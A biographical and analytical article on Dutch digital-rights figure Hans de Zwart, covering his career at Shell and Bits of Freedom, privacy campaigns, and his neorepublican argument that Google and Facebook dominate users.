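# Hans de Zwart: from learning technology at Shell to Bits of Freedom and academia

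## From physical education teacher to learning technology at Shell

Hans de Zwart is a Dutch philosopher of technology who teaches and does research at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (AUAS; Hogeschool van Amsterdam). He began his career as a physical education teacher at a secondary school in Amsterdam, then became a consultant on Moodle, open-source software for running online courses. By 2010 he was advising the oil company Shell on learning technology as an employee. From 1 October 2013 until September 2019 he was director of Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam organisation that campaigns for privacy and freedom of communication online. He later moved to AUAS.

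Most of what is public about the years before 2010 comes from De Zwart himself. His staff page at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, *H. de Zwart (Hans)*, lists his earlier posts in order but without years. While he was at Bits of Freedom, the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law carried nearly the same sentences on its page *Hans de Zwart*. A third version, the speakers' bureau The Next Speaker's *Hans de Zwart*, adds that the school where he taught was in Amsterdam Southeast. The three pages are worded so similarly that they count as about one source. The board of Bits of Freedom wrote its own short account when it appointed him, which confirms the teaching job and the one at Shell. It doesn't cover how long he taught or how he moved from physical education into software.

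### Moodle and Stoas Learning

A school or company that installs Moodle on a web server gets a site where every course has its own pages. Teachers use these pages to post readings, open discussion forums, set assignments and record grades, and students use them to hand in their work. Moodle is open source, so anyone may read, change and share its code, and nobody pays for a licence. The money goes instead to the work of installing the system, keeping it running, adapting its look, connecting it to other systems and teaching staff to use it, which is the kind of help a Moodle consultant sells.

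Part of the job is educational, since some schools need advice on teaching as much as on servers. Moodle is based on the theory that people learn by constructing knowledge together, but a contributor to EduTechWiki, the University of Geneva's wiki on educational technology, doubts that typical Moodle courses work that way. The contributor writes that students often do little more than post in a forum, download materials and upload assignments, and that Moodle may offer too many options.

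Stoas Learning, the firm De Zwart names in his biography, was in Wageningen. In *Making the next step*, Portier (2008) described joining it as a senior e-learning consultant in September 2008, while still finishing a plan for the University of Twente to introduce Blackboard, a commercial rival of Moodle. Portier remarked that such a plan has to cover a support organisation as well as the technical infrastructure. This gives a fair idea of e-learning consultancy, but doesn't show what De Zwart's own assignments were.

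His exact relation to Stoas is unclear. He calls himself a former Moodle consultant "for Stoas Learning". In *Hans de Zwart New Director, starting October 1st 2013* (2013), the board of Bits of Freedom wrote that before Shell he "had a company" specialising in open-source learning technologies, and did not mention Stoas. Both can be true, since a self-employed consultant can work for a firm under contract. In a 2011 interview, De Zwart said the steepest learning curves of his career were his first teaching job, the moment he "became an external consultant" and his move to a large multinational. That answer fits either version. The Stoas post is safer to repeat, because he has named it consistently for years, while only the board mentions the company.

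A long blog post from late 2009 is better evidence of what he knew about Moodle. He wrote it for people who had to run the software, after hearing Moodle's founder, Martin Dougiamas, present the plans for version 2.0 twice in Berlin. Every existing visual theme would need an update, most customisations and add-on modules probably would too, and course backups from version 1.9 would probably not restore (he later added that a workaround existed). Teachers would be able to make one activity depend on the completion of another, which De Zwart joked would please anyone who still followed the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. The system would also record for the first time when a learner had finished a course. He thought teaching would gain more from the ability to comment on nearly everything, because he had just taken a course in which commenting on other people's work was a core activity and had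 found the exchanges rich.

De Zwart had requested one of the new features himself on Moodle's public tracker. He wanted to be able to search the photo site Flickr for images under a particular Creative Commons licence and have Moodle attach that licence to the image. Creative Commons licences are standard licences that let others reuse a work. Dougiamas demonstrated the feature in both Berlin talks. For De Zwart, this showed that anyone could influence Moodle by joining the discussion around it, even without being a developer.

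The post also found readers outside the Netherlands. In *The roll out of Moodle 2.0*, Riley (2009) recommended De Zwart's "superb blog" to fellow economics teachers on 10 December. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quoted a line about Moodle's planned import of outside blogs: "Blogging should be done on a platform that is as open as possible." De Zwart argued that an open platform brings a larger audience, which makes the discussion more valuable. He added that this was why he did not use his employer's internal blogs.

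### Innovation adviser at Shell

That employer may already have been Shell, since a multinational is more likely than a Dutch e-learning consultancy to run internal blogs for its staff. But De Zwart did not name the company, and the year he joined Shell is unknown. The earliest firm date for his work there is 2010. Bert (2011) recalled in the interview series *We are the competent people* that they met that year at a workshop on learning innovation De Zwart had organised at Shell.

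De Zwart's title was Senior Innovation Adviser for Global HR and Learning Technologies. He worked in a small team within Shell's IT for human resources, with its main offices in different time zones. *Narration of Work* (Jarche, 2012) quotes at length his recommendations to that team, in which he suggested that he might tell colleagues about a meeting with a supplier who had a new learning product, or about progress in "rationalization of our learning portfolio", which presumably meant pruning the list of training applications that Shell maintained.

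He also tried out technologies in his own field by using them with other people. In April 2010 he invited readers of his blog to join an online reading group on *Learning in 3D*, Karl Kapp and Tony O'Driscoll's book about teaching and collaborating in three-dimensional virtual environments. According to the rules, which Kapp reproduced in a blog post with the same title as the book, the group would read ten chapters in ten weeks. Each week one or more members summarised a chapter on a blog and ended with a multiple-choice poll and a discussion question. The others posted comments on Twitter under a shared hashtag, and each tried to add a relevant link on Delicious, a bookmark-sharing site. On Monday the summarisers led a teleconference. Kapp said it was the most organised book club he knew of for the book.

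In *Learning in 3D*, a post of 30 April 2010, one participant wrote that discussing the book through the technology it described was a completely new reading experience and made readers more alert to the content. The participant disagreed with the book on a central point. Kapp and O'Driscoll expected the next phase of the web to be immersive, while the participant expected a "semantic" web that could answer complex questions instead of only finding documents. Kapp introduced the organiser as "Hans de Zwart of Amsterdam" and did not mention Shell, so the group looks like De Zwart's own initiative, related to his job but not part of it.

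De Zwart gave the fullest account of his views from these years in his interview with Bert, published on 2 February 2011. He said he was coming to believe that working and learning were becoming the same thing, at least for knowledge workers. He concluded that professionals are responsible for their own learning, just as they are for their own work. This left the company, including his own learning department, the modest role of creating the right environment.

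He spoke about sharing from his experience as a teacher, describing a "teacher paradox" in which the teacher always learns the most, because explaining something to others forces you to think about it a little harder. He published his blog under a Creative Commons licence and passed outside information on to colleagues through Shell's internal network. He argued that people who fear others will steal their material are mistaken, since he had gained far more from sharing his work than anyone had gained from using it. This is one man's experience, and his Shell salary meant he could afford to give his writing away. He still prefers sharing, and writes on his AUAS page that he likes technology to be "open" and dislikes intellectual property.

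When asked about his ideal environment, De Zwart said he needed autonomy and a decent internet connection, and quickly became very uncomfortable without either. When Bert asked about the "self-reliant" professional, De Zwart answered that more autonomy was good, but that a fulfilling life also takes some dependence on others. He suspected that the fashion for self-reliance had to do with people now being able to organise themselves without organisations.

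### The "Narrating your work" study

In the first half of 2011 De Zwart tested some of these ideas on his own team. Its members often did not know what the others were working on, whom they had met or what they were struggling with, and the time difference made them feel even more distant. He proposed that they "narrate" their work on Yammer, a microblogging service where employees post short messages and follow one another, much as on Twitter, but people outside the company cannot read the messages.

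Joining was voluntary, but those who joined had to pick one of three rhythms:

- a short message each time they met someone from outside the team, created a document or did anything other than answer email;
- one paragraph at the end of each day;
- a weekly review with two things that had gone well, two that had gone less well and two that were worrying them.

De Zwart preferred the first two. Members could post to the whole company under a common tag or stay inside a private group, and he recommended posting to the whole company because it left more room for chance encounters. Members promised only to write updates, not to read each other's.

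When he put the plan on his blog, a reader commented that someone who spends nine hours on a report would have one line to post, while someone who talks to ten people could fill two pages and would look busier. The reader added that staff might spend time trying to seem important, and asked who outside Shell would validate the results.

Researchers at Glasgow Caledonian University partly answered that last question. Margaryan, Boursinou and colleagues, with De Zwart as fourth author, evaluated the trial in *Narrating your work* (2015), published in the journal *Knowledge Management Research & Practice*. They ran a survey, then held semi-structured interviews (a fixed list of topics, with room to depart from it), and analysed the updates that team members had posted. They concluded that participants saw the practice as a valid and practical way to share knowledge and feel more connected. They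 also identified what could hinder or help its future use and recommended ways to introduce it.

De Zwart had published his own, more pointed conclusions on his blog in July 2011. He advised against making the practice formal or mandatory, because many participants had disliked that about the experiment. In his plan, he had jokingly warned them that they would be "policed". He wanted colleagues to help one another turn narration into a habit. He also now wanted both a private group in which the team could be itself and open groups on particular topics for everyone else. Jarche, who writes about learning in networked organisations, welcomed the combination because it supports both close and looser working relationships.

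The evidence is thin. According to Jarche, the team had 17 members, all in one line of business at one company. The three methods recorded what people thought and wrote, so they can show that the team liked the practice but not that it made them work faster or better. De Zwart had designed the trial, belonged to the team and co-wrote the evaluation. Accounts differ on how long the trial lasted. He planned two months and Jarche reports two, but Margaryan and colleagues write of "the month in which the approach was being trialled". Perhaps they studied half of a longer experiment. Either way, it was too short to show whether the habit would last once the novelty had worn off.

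In 2011, De Zwart imagined a future in which not sharing what you are up to at work would be "out of the norm". Such a norm would put pressure on people who prefer to keep quiet, which seems at odds with his next job, since he was soon to lead an organisation that defends privacy. He softened the point elsewhere in his recommendations by rejecting compulsion and asking for a private room. But he was thinking about openness between colleagues, and he did not address an employer's power to read along.

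### Digital rights before 2013

He was already thinking about that kind of power elsewhere. He listed civil rights among his interests on slides for his Moodle presentations, and in March 2011, a month after the interview with Bert, he wrote a blog post about deleting his Facebook account. The post is more telling than the slides because its date places it in his Shell years, at roughly the time he was asking colleagues to post daily on another company's social network.

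According to Bits of Freedom's board, he already played an important role in its network of volunteers before his appointment, including as a guest speaker. The board also praised his "solid background and broad network" in digital rights. Praise is normal in such an announcement, but the claim about his earlier role is good evidence because an organisation knows who its own volunteers are. The board gave no dates or subjects for his talks.

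Bits of Freedom began looking for a new director in the spring of 2013 and chose De Zwart over the summer. It did not explain why he wanted to leave Shell, and he gives no reason in his biography. The closest thing to an explanation is an answer he gave in the 2011 interview, less than three years before he changed jobs. Bert asked whether he saw himself doing something completely different in five or ten years. De Zwart thought it very likely, and hoped that the work would still involve thinking about "how I can affect social practice through technology".

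## Director of Bits of Freedom, 2013 to 2019

De Zwart started as director on 1 October 2013. His predecessor, Ot van Daalen, had led the organisation for four years. Bits of Freedom announced that Van Daalen would stay until early 2014 to support the transition.

The staff of Bits of Freedom defend privacy and free communication online by commenting on bills, briefing politicians in The Hague and Brussels, requesting government documents, going to court and appearing on television. They also make tools for the public, such as My Data Done Right, a website launched in October 2018 that helps people ask a company or institution for the data it holds on them. Thousands sent a request in the first two months. Every year Bits of Freedom holds the Big Brother Awards for the worst offenders against privacy. In 2016 the audience gave its award to the health minister, Edith Schippers, for a bill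 that would have made it easier for insurers to see medical files. The cabinet did not withdraw the bill until 2019, so the award was probably not the reason.

De Zwart left on his own initiative. He had always felt that nobody should lead the organisation for too long, and he announced his departure while it was in good health. The board began looking for a successor at the start of 2019. On 19 June it announced, in Bits of Freedom's *Evelyn Austin our new Director from 23 September 2019* (2019), that Austin would take over on 23 September and De Zwart would stay until 1 January 2020 for the handover. According to Bits of Freedom's annual report for 2019, he stayed until 31 December. The report dates the change of director to October, which is presumably a rounding.

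### Money, staff and volunteers

Bits of Freedom is funded by donations and has rules about whose it accepts. In De Zwart's time, it aimed to get at least a third of its income from individuals, at least a third from foundations and at most a third from companies. No single company could give more than a tenth of the financial reserve, or about €31,000 at the end of 2018. It normally refused government money. Today, Bits of Freedom caps a company's yearly donation at 2.5% of the budget.

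Bits of Freedom's *Our finances* and the later annual reports cover the years from 2015, De Zwart's second full year, to 2019. The amounts are in thousands of euros.

| Year | Total income | Total spending | Income from individuals | Income from foundations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 599 | 509 | 181 | 325 |
| 2016 | 703 | 616 | 197 | 324 |
| 2017 | 636 | 644 | 242 | 276 |
| 2018 | 690 | 630 | 296 | 207 |
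| 2019 | 654 | 632 | 297 | 208 |

Income in 2019 was only 9% higher than in 2015, and lower than in 2016, but its sources changed. The Adessium Foundation, then the largest funder, was winding down its support, from €160,000 in 2017 to €40,000 in 2019. Over the whole period, yearly income from foundations fell by €117,000, while income from individuals rose by €116,000. Individuals supplied 28% of income in 2016, which was below the organisation's own minimum, and 46% in 2019. The number of regular donors rose from 2,447 at the start of 2017 to 3,122 at the start of 2020.

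This is a solid, if unglamorous, result for a director, because support from three thousand donors cannot end with one decision the way a foundation's can. When he left, Bits of Freedom still expected a funding gap of between €10,000 and €80,000 in each of the coming years.

The staff hardly grew. Bits of Freedom's *Jaarsverslag* for 2016 lists nine people in the office, including De Zwart. The organisation budgeted for the equivalent of 7.6 full-time jobs in 2017 and 7.7 in 2019. Most of the growth came later, and in February 2025 Bits of Freedom had just hired its sixteenth employee (Bits of Freedom, 2025).

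The number of volunteers is less certain. The announcement of June 2019 mentions 750 regular volunteers, while the annual reports for 2018 and 2019 give only "hundreds". The board wrote that the group had "skyrocketed" through Austin's initiative, but gave no earlier figure. Austin had joined in 2014 as the organisation's first "movement builder", and the first local chapters, in Groningen and Eindhoven, also started while she had that job. The board had every reason to be generous to its new director, but it also praised De Zwart in the same text and could easily have credited him with the growth.

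### The referendum on the intelligence services law

The largest campaign of these years concerned the Intelligence and Security Services Act, which opponents called the "dragnet law". It allowed the Dutch secret services to intercept communications in bulk, including those of people not suspected of anything. Bits of Freedom's *Annual Report 2017* lists resistance to the law among the year's highlights. A group of students then brought about an advisory referendum, held in March 2018.

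Bits of Freedom spent the entire first quarter of the year campaigning for a "No" vote. It focused on undecided voters, so it did not argue against secret services as such. It argued that a vote against this law was a vote for a better one, and drew up five improvements that its speakers mentioned wherever they went. Staff checked claims by ministers, parties and the services, and publicly corrected those they thought untrue. Volunteers handed out flyers in dozens of cities. For three months, someone from the organisation spoke at an event nearly every evening. A subsidy of €49,978 from the state's referendum committee paid for the radio and television commercials, an exception to the rule against government money. Bits of Freedom defended the exception by saying that the committee funded supporters, opponents and neutral campaigns alike.

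For months the polls had predicted a "Yes", but the official result was 49.4% against the law and 46.5% for it, with the remaining ballots blank. Bits of Freedom wrote that "a majority" had voted against, which is true only if blank votes are excluded. The turnaround in the polls is consistent with the campaign having worked, but the students and other opponents were also campaigning, and nobody can say how many votes the flyers and commercials changed.

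The government was free to ignore the advice and mostly did. It proposed some changes, mainly a requirement that the services use their powers in as targeted a way as possible, but let the law take effect before parliament had discussed them. Bits of Freedom called the changes cosmetic. It joined with human rights organisations, journalists, lawyers and several companies to ask a court to suspend parts of the law until parliament had decided, but the coalition lost these summary proceedings (a fast procedure for urgent cases). When the amendments reached parliament in 2019, Bits of Freedom wrote some of its own and offered them to various parties, but it accepted that bulk interception would stay in the law.

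It argued afterwards that the vote had still been useful, because it had started the first broad Dutch debate about how far the state may look into people's lives, and because a defeat would have encouraged politicians to go further. The first claim is plausible, but the second is a guess. The slogan "A better law" made it easy for hesitant voters to say no, but it may also have made it just as easy for the government to answer with modest improvements.

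As director, De Zwart was responsible for daily and strategic management, so he was accountable for the decisions to spend three months on one campaign and to accept state funding for it. Others did much of the visible work. On the night of the result, for example, Ton Siedsma, a staff member with a legal background, explained the outcome on the national broadcaster.

Bits of Freedom had another success against the secret services in January 2018, when the ministers published the yearly number of wiretaps by the services and promised to do so every year. The organisation had fought for these figures in court for eight years, starting before De Zwart arrived, and the highest court had repeatedly told the ministers to either explain the secrecy better or publish. The link between the organisation's work and the outcome is much clearer here than in the referendum, but part of the credit belongs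 to Van Daalen's years.

### YouTube, Facebook and the police

Austin, while still movement builder, led the work on how platforms treat speech. In 2018 YouTube suspended the account of Women on Waves, a Dutch women's rights organisation, three times, without good reason according to Bits of Freedom. Austin took the case to the press, and *Nieuwsuur*, a national current affairs programme, covered it. Bits of Freedom did not report any resulting change in YouTube's rules.

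The case against Facebook got further. Facebook had told the Dutch House of Representatives how it was trying to stop election manipulation, including through measures against unwanted political advertisements. In 2019 Bits of Freedom announced that it had proved this account false, and the board again credited Austin. The House and several ministries then invited the organisation to explain why self-regulation falls short. Bits of Freedom said that Facebook had "lied", which implies that the company knew its account was false.

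Bits of Freedom criticised YouTube for blocking too much and Facebook for blocking too little. The criticisms were consistent because it thought neither company should have so much to decide. In 2019 it published an analysis of the dominance of a few platforms under the motto "fix the system, not the symptoms". Its plans for that year had traced the problem to a business model built on exploiting data. Changing the system, however, is a slow remedy for an organisation that has just lost its YouTube account.

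The same worry about private companies judging speech led Bits of Freedom to campaign against Article 13 of the new European copyright directive, which pushed platforms towards filtering uploads automatically. Bits of Freedom and its European partners mobilised more than 150,000 people. It said it had persuaded a majority of the Dutch members of the European Parliament to vote against the whole directive, but the directive passed. Bits of Freedom had more success in 2018 in a smaller dispute over an app from the Dutch public broadcaster, NPO, that only worked if viewers agreed to tracking. It wrote an angry blog post and, with the Consumers' Association, a letter. NPO stopped personalising the advertisements at once and released a version that worked without tracking a few months later.

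De Zwart's influence is easier to see in the subjects Bits of Freedom chose than in any single campaign. Bits of Freedom wrote in its farewell to him that he had widened its agenda to include digital technology in public space, profiling and discrimination, and social inequality. Its work in 2018 supports this, though farewells tend to flatter. The police in Roermond were experimenting with a system that profiled every car entering the town and estimated the chance that it carried pickpockets. Bits of Freedom opposed the experiment and coordinated its position on predictive policing with Amnesty and Controle Alt Delete, a group that works on ethnic profiling. De Zwart also gave attention to diversity and working conditions inside the office. A formal diversity policy followed in 2019, his last year.

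### "I have nothing to hide"

De Zwart also kept publishing under his own name, with articles about Google Maps (2015), Facebook and ethnic profiling (2016), counter-terrorism policy (2017) and Google and truth (2018). He had already raised many of the concerns of his directorship in a 2014 lecture. Bits of Freedom published the English text as *During World War II, we did have something to hide* (2015).

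The occasion was the Godwin lecture, held yearly around the Dutch Liberation Day. De Zwart appears to have given the first, judging by the numbering of later editions. The lecture is named after the American lawyer Mike Godwin, who observed in 1990 that the longer an online discussion lasts, the more likely someone is to bring up Hitler or the Nazis. People have since used "Godwin's law" to reprimand anyone who makes a Nazi comparison, but the lecture's speaker is allowed to make one.

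De Zwart's comparison starts with Amsterdam's population register, which held the details of 70,000 Jews and helped the German occupier check identity cards. On 27 March 1943, resistance members entered the building dressed as policemen, sedated the guards and set fire to the files. Sympathisers in the fire brigade came late and used more water than they needed, but the cards were packed so tightly that only about 15% burned. The Germans executed twelve members of the group that July.

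De Zwart then turned to a 2009 law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six to twelve months. The records included details such as who called whom, when and from where, but not what people said or wrote. To show how much such records reveal, his colleague Siedsma had given a journalist a week of his own data. From about fifteen thousand data points, the journalist and a team of researchers worked out Siedsma's working hours, his commute and his love of cycling. They also suspected they could tell his religion.

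People often told De Zwart that they had nothing to hide. He had come to believe that only privileged people say this, those who trust their government and are not on the margins of society. Activists in Syria, asylum seekers and people who depend on the Dutch unemployment agency do not say it. Sometimes he answered, "We did have something to hide during World War II." His point was that whether information about you is harmless depends on who holds it, and that a government's files can still exist after another government takes over.

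He added an example from his seven years as a teacher at the Open Schoolgemeenschap Bijlmer. He still worked there in 2005, when the Netherlands made it compulsory to show identification to the police on request. He soon noticed that officers regularly stopped black pupils to ask for their papers but never asked white pupils. This is one teacher's observation, but it makes his argument less dependent on the war, because the law affected some people more than others without any change of regime.

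He also ran a small protest. From December 2013 he carried a *Lichtbildausweis*, an official-looking card that a German civil rights group sells for ten euros, and showed it wherever someone asked for identification. People nearly always accepted it. In April 2014 he used it at the Dutch parliament, where his team was to give a workshop on big data, and a doorman recognised it as a fake. De Zwart handed over his real passport, but the police arrested him and held him for five and a half hours. In the cell he noticed that he adapted at once, asking permission for everything and wondering whether ringing again for the toilet would annoy the guards. This experience of dependence is closely related to the idea of freedom he set out in a conference paper four years later.

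Many people told De Zwart that parliament obviously has to know who its visitors are. He replied that searching visitors for weapons made sense, but citizens should be able to bring a grievance to their representatives in relative anonymity. The principle is attractive, but it fits his own case badly, since he had come as an invited guest and the staff were checking names against a list.

The last historical comparison in the lecture is with IBM. De Zwart drew on the journalist Edwin Black, who describes how the company's German subsidiary supplied punch-card machines for the 1933 census and later to administer the camps. Black believes that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but with fewer victims. De Zwart compared this with IBM's advertising for "smart cities", in which linked data about transport, energy and health care lead to "smarter decisions", and asked who would make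 those decisions. He expected society to be divided into governments and large companies that have the data, and citizens who do not.

A historian could object that the argument relies on a doubtful fact. In *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, Tammes (2009) compared the registration of Jews with the percentage of victims across 21 countries and areas, and across all Dutch municipalities, and found that registration by itself had no significant effect. Belgium also registered its Jews, in a separate register that the Netherlands did not have, and a larger share of them survived. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, the SS had no lists, so they seized men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. But 65% of the Jews of Antwerp died, against 37% in Brussels, and one historian whom Tammes cites attributes this partly to earlier and more precise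 registration in Antwerp.

This is a serious problem for anyone who says that the files decided how many people died. A more recent essay, *‘Nie wieder’ also means*, comes close to that claim when it attributes the tracking down of so many Dutch Jews partly to the country's "perfect" records. De Zwart's answer to "I have nothing to hide" requires only the weaker claim that an occupier would want the register and could use it against people who had seen no harm in it. Both the resistance and the Germans who used the register believed this.

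The other weakness is that the Netherlands in 2014 was not an occupied country and had working courts. A few weeks before the lecture, the Court of Justice of the European Union had struck down the European rules behind the data retention law. DutchNews.nl's *Court overturns Dutch data retention law, privacy more important* (2015) reported that a Dutch court set aside the law itself on 11 March 2015, in a case brought by lawyers, journalists and three small telecoms firms. The judges shared De Zwart's view that the law went too far. But a defender of the law could say that this is the difference between a democracy and an occupation, and that the wartime example does not address a real difficulty for the police, who cannot go back and collect records on someone nobody suspected at the time. De Zwart's best reply is in the history he told. Courts can stop a government from collecting more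 data, but anyone who later seizes power can still use the files it has already collected.

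## His argument that large technology companies make people less free

The Godwin lecture was mainly about governments and the files they keep. Four years later De Zwart applied a similar worry to companies. In *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament*, which he presented at the Amsterdam Privacy Conference in October 2018, he argued that Google and Facebook make people less free, even people who have never noticed either company getting in their way. Philip Pettit, the philosopher whose theory he relies on most, was also on the programme, with a talk listed for 6 October in PhilEvents' *Privacy and Freedom*.

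De Zwart listed both Bits of Freedom and the University of Amsterdam as his affiliations on the paper. He was presumably studying philosophy at the university while he ran Bits of Freedom, but neither the paper nor his staff page at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences mentions a degree, and the dates are unknown. The newest sources he cites are from July 2017, so he probably wrote most of the text more than a year before the conference. He has stayed with the subject, and his PhilPeople profile mentions a doctoral thesis in the same tradition.

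### Why he felt freer without Google

The paper starts from the puzzle of why De Zwart felt "liberated" after he decided to stop using Google in early 2014, even though he was worse off by most measures. He had deleted his Facebook account years before, but Google still supplied his search engine, news reader, photo album, maps, email and calendar. He moved his email elsewhere and installed open-source replacements for several of the other services. He could no longer find old emails easily, had to maintain the software himself and was probably easier to hack. OpenStreetMap was also much less convenient than Google Maps.

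On the usual view of political freedom, as non-interference, De Zwart had gained no freedom. In a 1958 lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described this negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Google had not obstructed De Zwart, and nobody had forced him to use it. One could even say he had become less free, because he now had fewer functions than before.

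He found his explanation in the work of Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner. Both are neorepublicans, who revive an idea of freedom from ancient Rome and from later English and American opponents of kings. Their model of an unfree person is the slave. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes for years, but only because the master lets him. Skinner and Pettit call this dependence domination, and they count it as a loss of freedom even if the master never interferes. A law that interferes with people does not dominate them as long as they can force it to follow their interests.

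Pettit sets three conditions for domination. One party dominates another if:

- it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
- it can do so on an arbitrary basis, without having to consider the other's interests;
- the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

De Zwart's evidence about Google and Facebook bears on each of these conditions, though he does not apply them one by one. For the capacity to interfere, he uses Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, which he breaks into four steps. A company collects as much data about people as it can, uses analysts and machine learning to look for patterns, turns the patterns into predictions of behaviour, and sells the predictions, mostly to advertisers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned more than four-fifths of its revenue from advertising in early 2017. To make useful predictions, the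 company must also experiment constantly on users, which teaches it how to influence them.

The power is arbitrary because users have no control over the company. Google's customers are advertisers, so according to Zuboff it does not depend on the population it serves the way older corporations did. Users also could not negotiate its terms of service, which allowed Google to keep their searches for an undefined period and to stop providing a service at any time. Skinner describes a slave as someone within another person's "jurisdiction", and De Zwart writes that users who accept such terms literally step into the company's jurisdiction.

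He points out that people now use these companies' services to talk to friends, shop, read and find their way, and refusing to use them has drawbacks. He once waited alone at a gym with his sports bag because the others had called off the basketball game on WhatsApp, which Facebook owns.

De Zwart also borrows a comparison from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who likens users producing data to tenant farmers working a feudal lord's land. In a footnote, he admits that he is deeply uncomfortable comparing life online with serfdom, let alone slavery. He defends the comparison only for the structure of dependence and calls the consequences "incomparable". This concession is necessary, but it leaves open how much freedom a Google user loses.

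### Three Facebook studies

To show how much these companies could do, De Zwart cites three studies that Facebook researchers published between 2012 and 2014. In one, the researchers delivered messages about voting to 61 million users during the 2010 US congressional elections. They estimated that this brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through social contacts. The total of 340,000 is roughly one extra vote for every 180 users, a small effect that could still decide a close election if Facebook showed the message only to likely supporters of one side. De Zwart himself concludes only that Facebook could raise turnout significantly if it wanted to.

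For the second study, the researchers followed 3.9 million users for 17 days and counted how often they typed something and then did not post it. They found that 71% did so. De Zwart correctly concluded that Facebook can track what people type before they press send. He added that it has "no qualms" about looking at what people had decided not to share. This does not follow from the count, because a company can record that someone abandoned a post without reading it.

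The third study caused a scandal. For one week, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts from friends appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts, and the opposite happened to those who saw fewer negative ones. The journal's editors later expressed concern about whether the participants had properly consented. Journalists found that the participants probably included children aged 13 to 18, and that Facebook had added "research" to its terms only after the experiment.

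De Zwart overstated the study's result when he took it to mean that Facebook "can manipulate our emotions at will". That would require Facebook to produce a chosen feeling in a chosen person. He gives the direction of the change but not its size, and with almost 700,000 people a statistical test can detect an average shift far too small for any of them to notice. The researchers also measured what people wrote, which is not always what they feel. The study is better evidence that Facebook's power is arbitrary than that it is strong, since the company could experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without asking them and without their noticing.

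De Zwart says that all three studies reveal much more potential than actual interference. But changing someone's news feed to see whether it makes them gloomier is actual interference, though mild, and a follower of Berlin can object to it without relying on Skinner or Pettit.

### The friendly giant

De Zwart thinks non-interference fails most clearly when people do not know what is going on. In an example he takes from the political theorist Andrew Roberts, someone copies embarrassing passages from a diary and shows them to a third party, and the diarist never finds out. Nobody has stopped the diarist from doing anything. Republicans can still say that the diarist has lost freedom, because the others now have information they could use to remove or misrepresent the diarist's options. De Zwart concludes that liberals can argue against surveillance capitalism only to the extent that people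 are aware of it.

He had already described a liberal who disagrees, Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit and Skinner. Kramer imagines a man in a room whose only door someone else has locked. The man is unfree to leave even if he never tries the door and so never learns that it is locked. Kramer therefore also believes that people can be unfree without knowing it, but he disagrees with the republicans about power that nobody uses.

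Kramer imagines a giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community. The giant knows he could rule the others, but he loathes the idea and goes to live alone in a cave in the hills. According to Kramer, Pettit would have to call him a dominator, even though the giant takes no options away from anyone. Kramer thinks this makes no sense. In his view, people's freedom depends on the combinations of things they are able to do, and someone else's power reduces it only to the extent that that person is likely to use it.

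Pettit replies that the neighbours may well be relieved when the giant moves to his cave, but they have no reason to think they are any freer than before. He supports this with an account of what he calls alien control. Suppose one person watches another and is ready to step in, only if necessary. As long as the second person does what the first wants, the first is in control without stepping in. The second can no longer simply think "I can do that", because it is true only as long as the first does not object.

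This describes a supervisor well, but it fits a hermit who has stopped watching less well. Pettit's reply to the example of the giant in his cave mostly restates what Kramer denies. De Zwart does not need to settle their dispute because Google and Facebook, unlike the giant, record what people do and decide every day what to show them. Some interference is almost certain, so Kramer would have to count it too, and they would then disagree only about how much it matters.

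*A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, a doctoral dissertation by Hoeksema (2025), opens with a case that favours Pettit more. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. He dismissed its leadership and about half of its staff, restored many banned accounts and briefly banned several journalists. He also held a poll on whether he should step down as head of the company, and 57.5% of more than 17 million votes were in favour. He stepped down some months later but remained the owner, and only his own promise had obliged him to go. Users who had been content with the old management discovered how much had depended on who owned the company, and that a less friendly owner could always take over.

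Kramer could answer that the chance of a takeover belongs in his calculation too. But outsiders can hardly estimate what a secretive company, or its next owner, is likely to do. Pettit's theory has the practical advantage that they only need to ask whether anything would stop the company.

De Zwart ends the paper by warning about what domination does to people's characters. Skinner cites the Roman historians Sallust and Tacitus, who feared that a nation under arbitrary power would lose its energy and talents. De Zwart sees a modern version in *WALL·E*, the 2008 animated film in which a corporation keeps humanity entertained, overfed and helpless. He had felt something like the Roman version in the police cell in 2014, when he began asking permission for everything, but he knew that he was in a cell. By his own account, most users barely know that they are unfree, so fear of a master cannot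 explain their passivity. In the film, comfort makes people passive, but he has no evidence beyond the comparison that it does the same to users.

### Can people simply leave?

De Zwart's own departure from Google is an awkward example for his argument, because a slave cannot choose to leave his master. He reports that Pettit regards an offer as alien control only if people are unable to refuse it. Google's services are offers, and De Zwart was able to refuse them.

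He answers that refusing is becoming too hard. In the paper he writes that the consequence of opting out is mostly some awkwardness, but "soon it will be ostracism". Hoeksema cites evidence that points the other way, a large survey in several countries by the competition lawyer Pinar Akman (2021). She found that people commonly switch between online services or use several at once, and that many have given some up. Few were willing to pay to avoid advertising and data collection: 7% for a search engine and 10% for a social network. This suggests that many people stay because the services are good and free. But most of them did not understand how Google and Facebook make their money, so their choice to stay was not well informed.

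De Zwart was also unusually well equipped to leave these companies' services. He had earned his living with open-source software and still runs his own systems. Leaving is harder for someone who cannot install a mail server or a photo album, and a theory of freedom should not depend on a skill that few people have.

Hoeksema takes the objection seriously and discusses the philosopher Christopher McCammon's test for excluding trivial cases from the concept of domination. A shop assistant can refuse to sell you sweets, but you can go elsewhere or do without. A drug dealer who refuses an addict has much more power, because the addict cannot bear the consequences of saying no to him. Hoeksema places most users of X (formerly Twitter) somewhere in between. Leaving is harder for them than it looks, partly because their contacts are there, but they "are not left at the mercy" of the platform or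 its owner.

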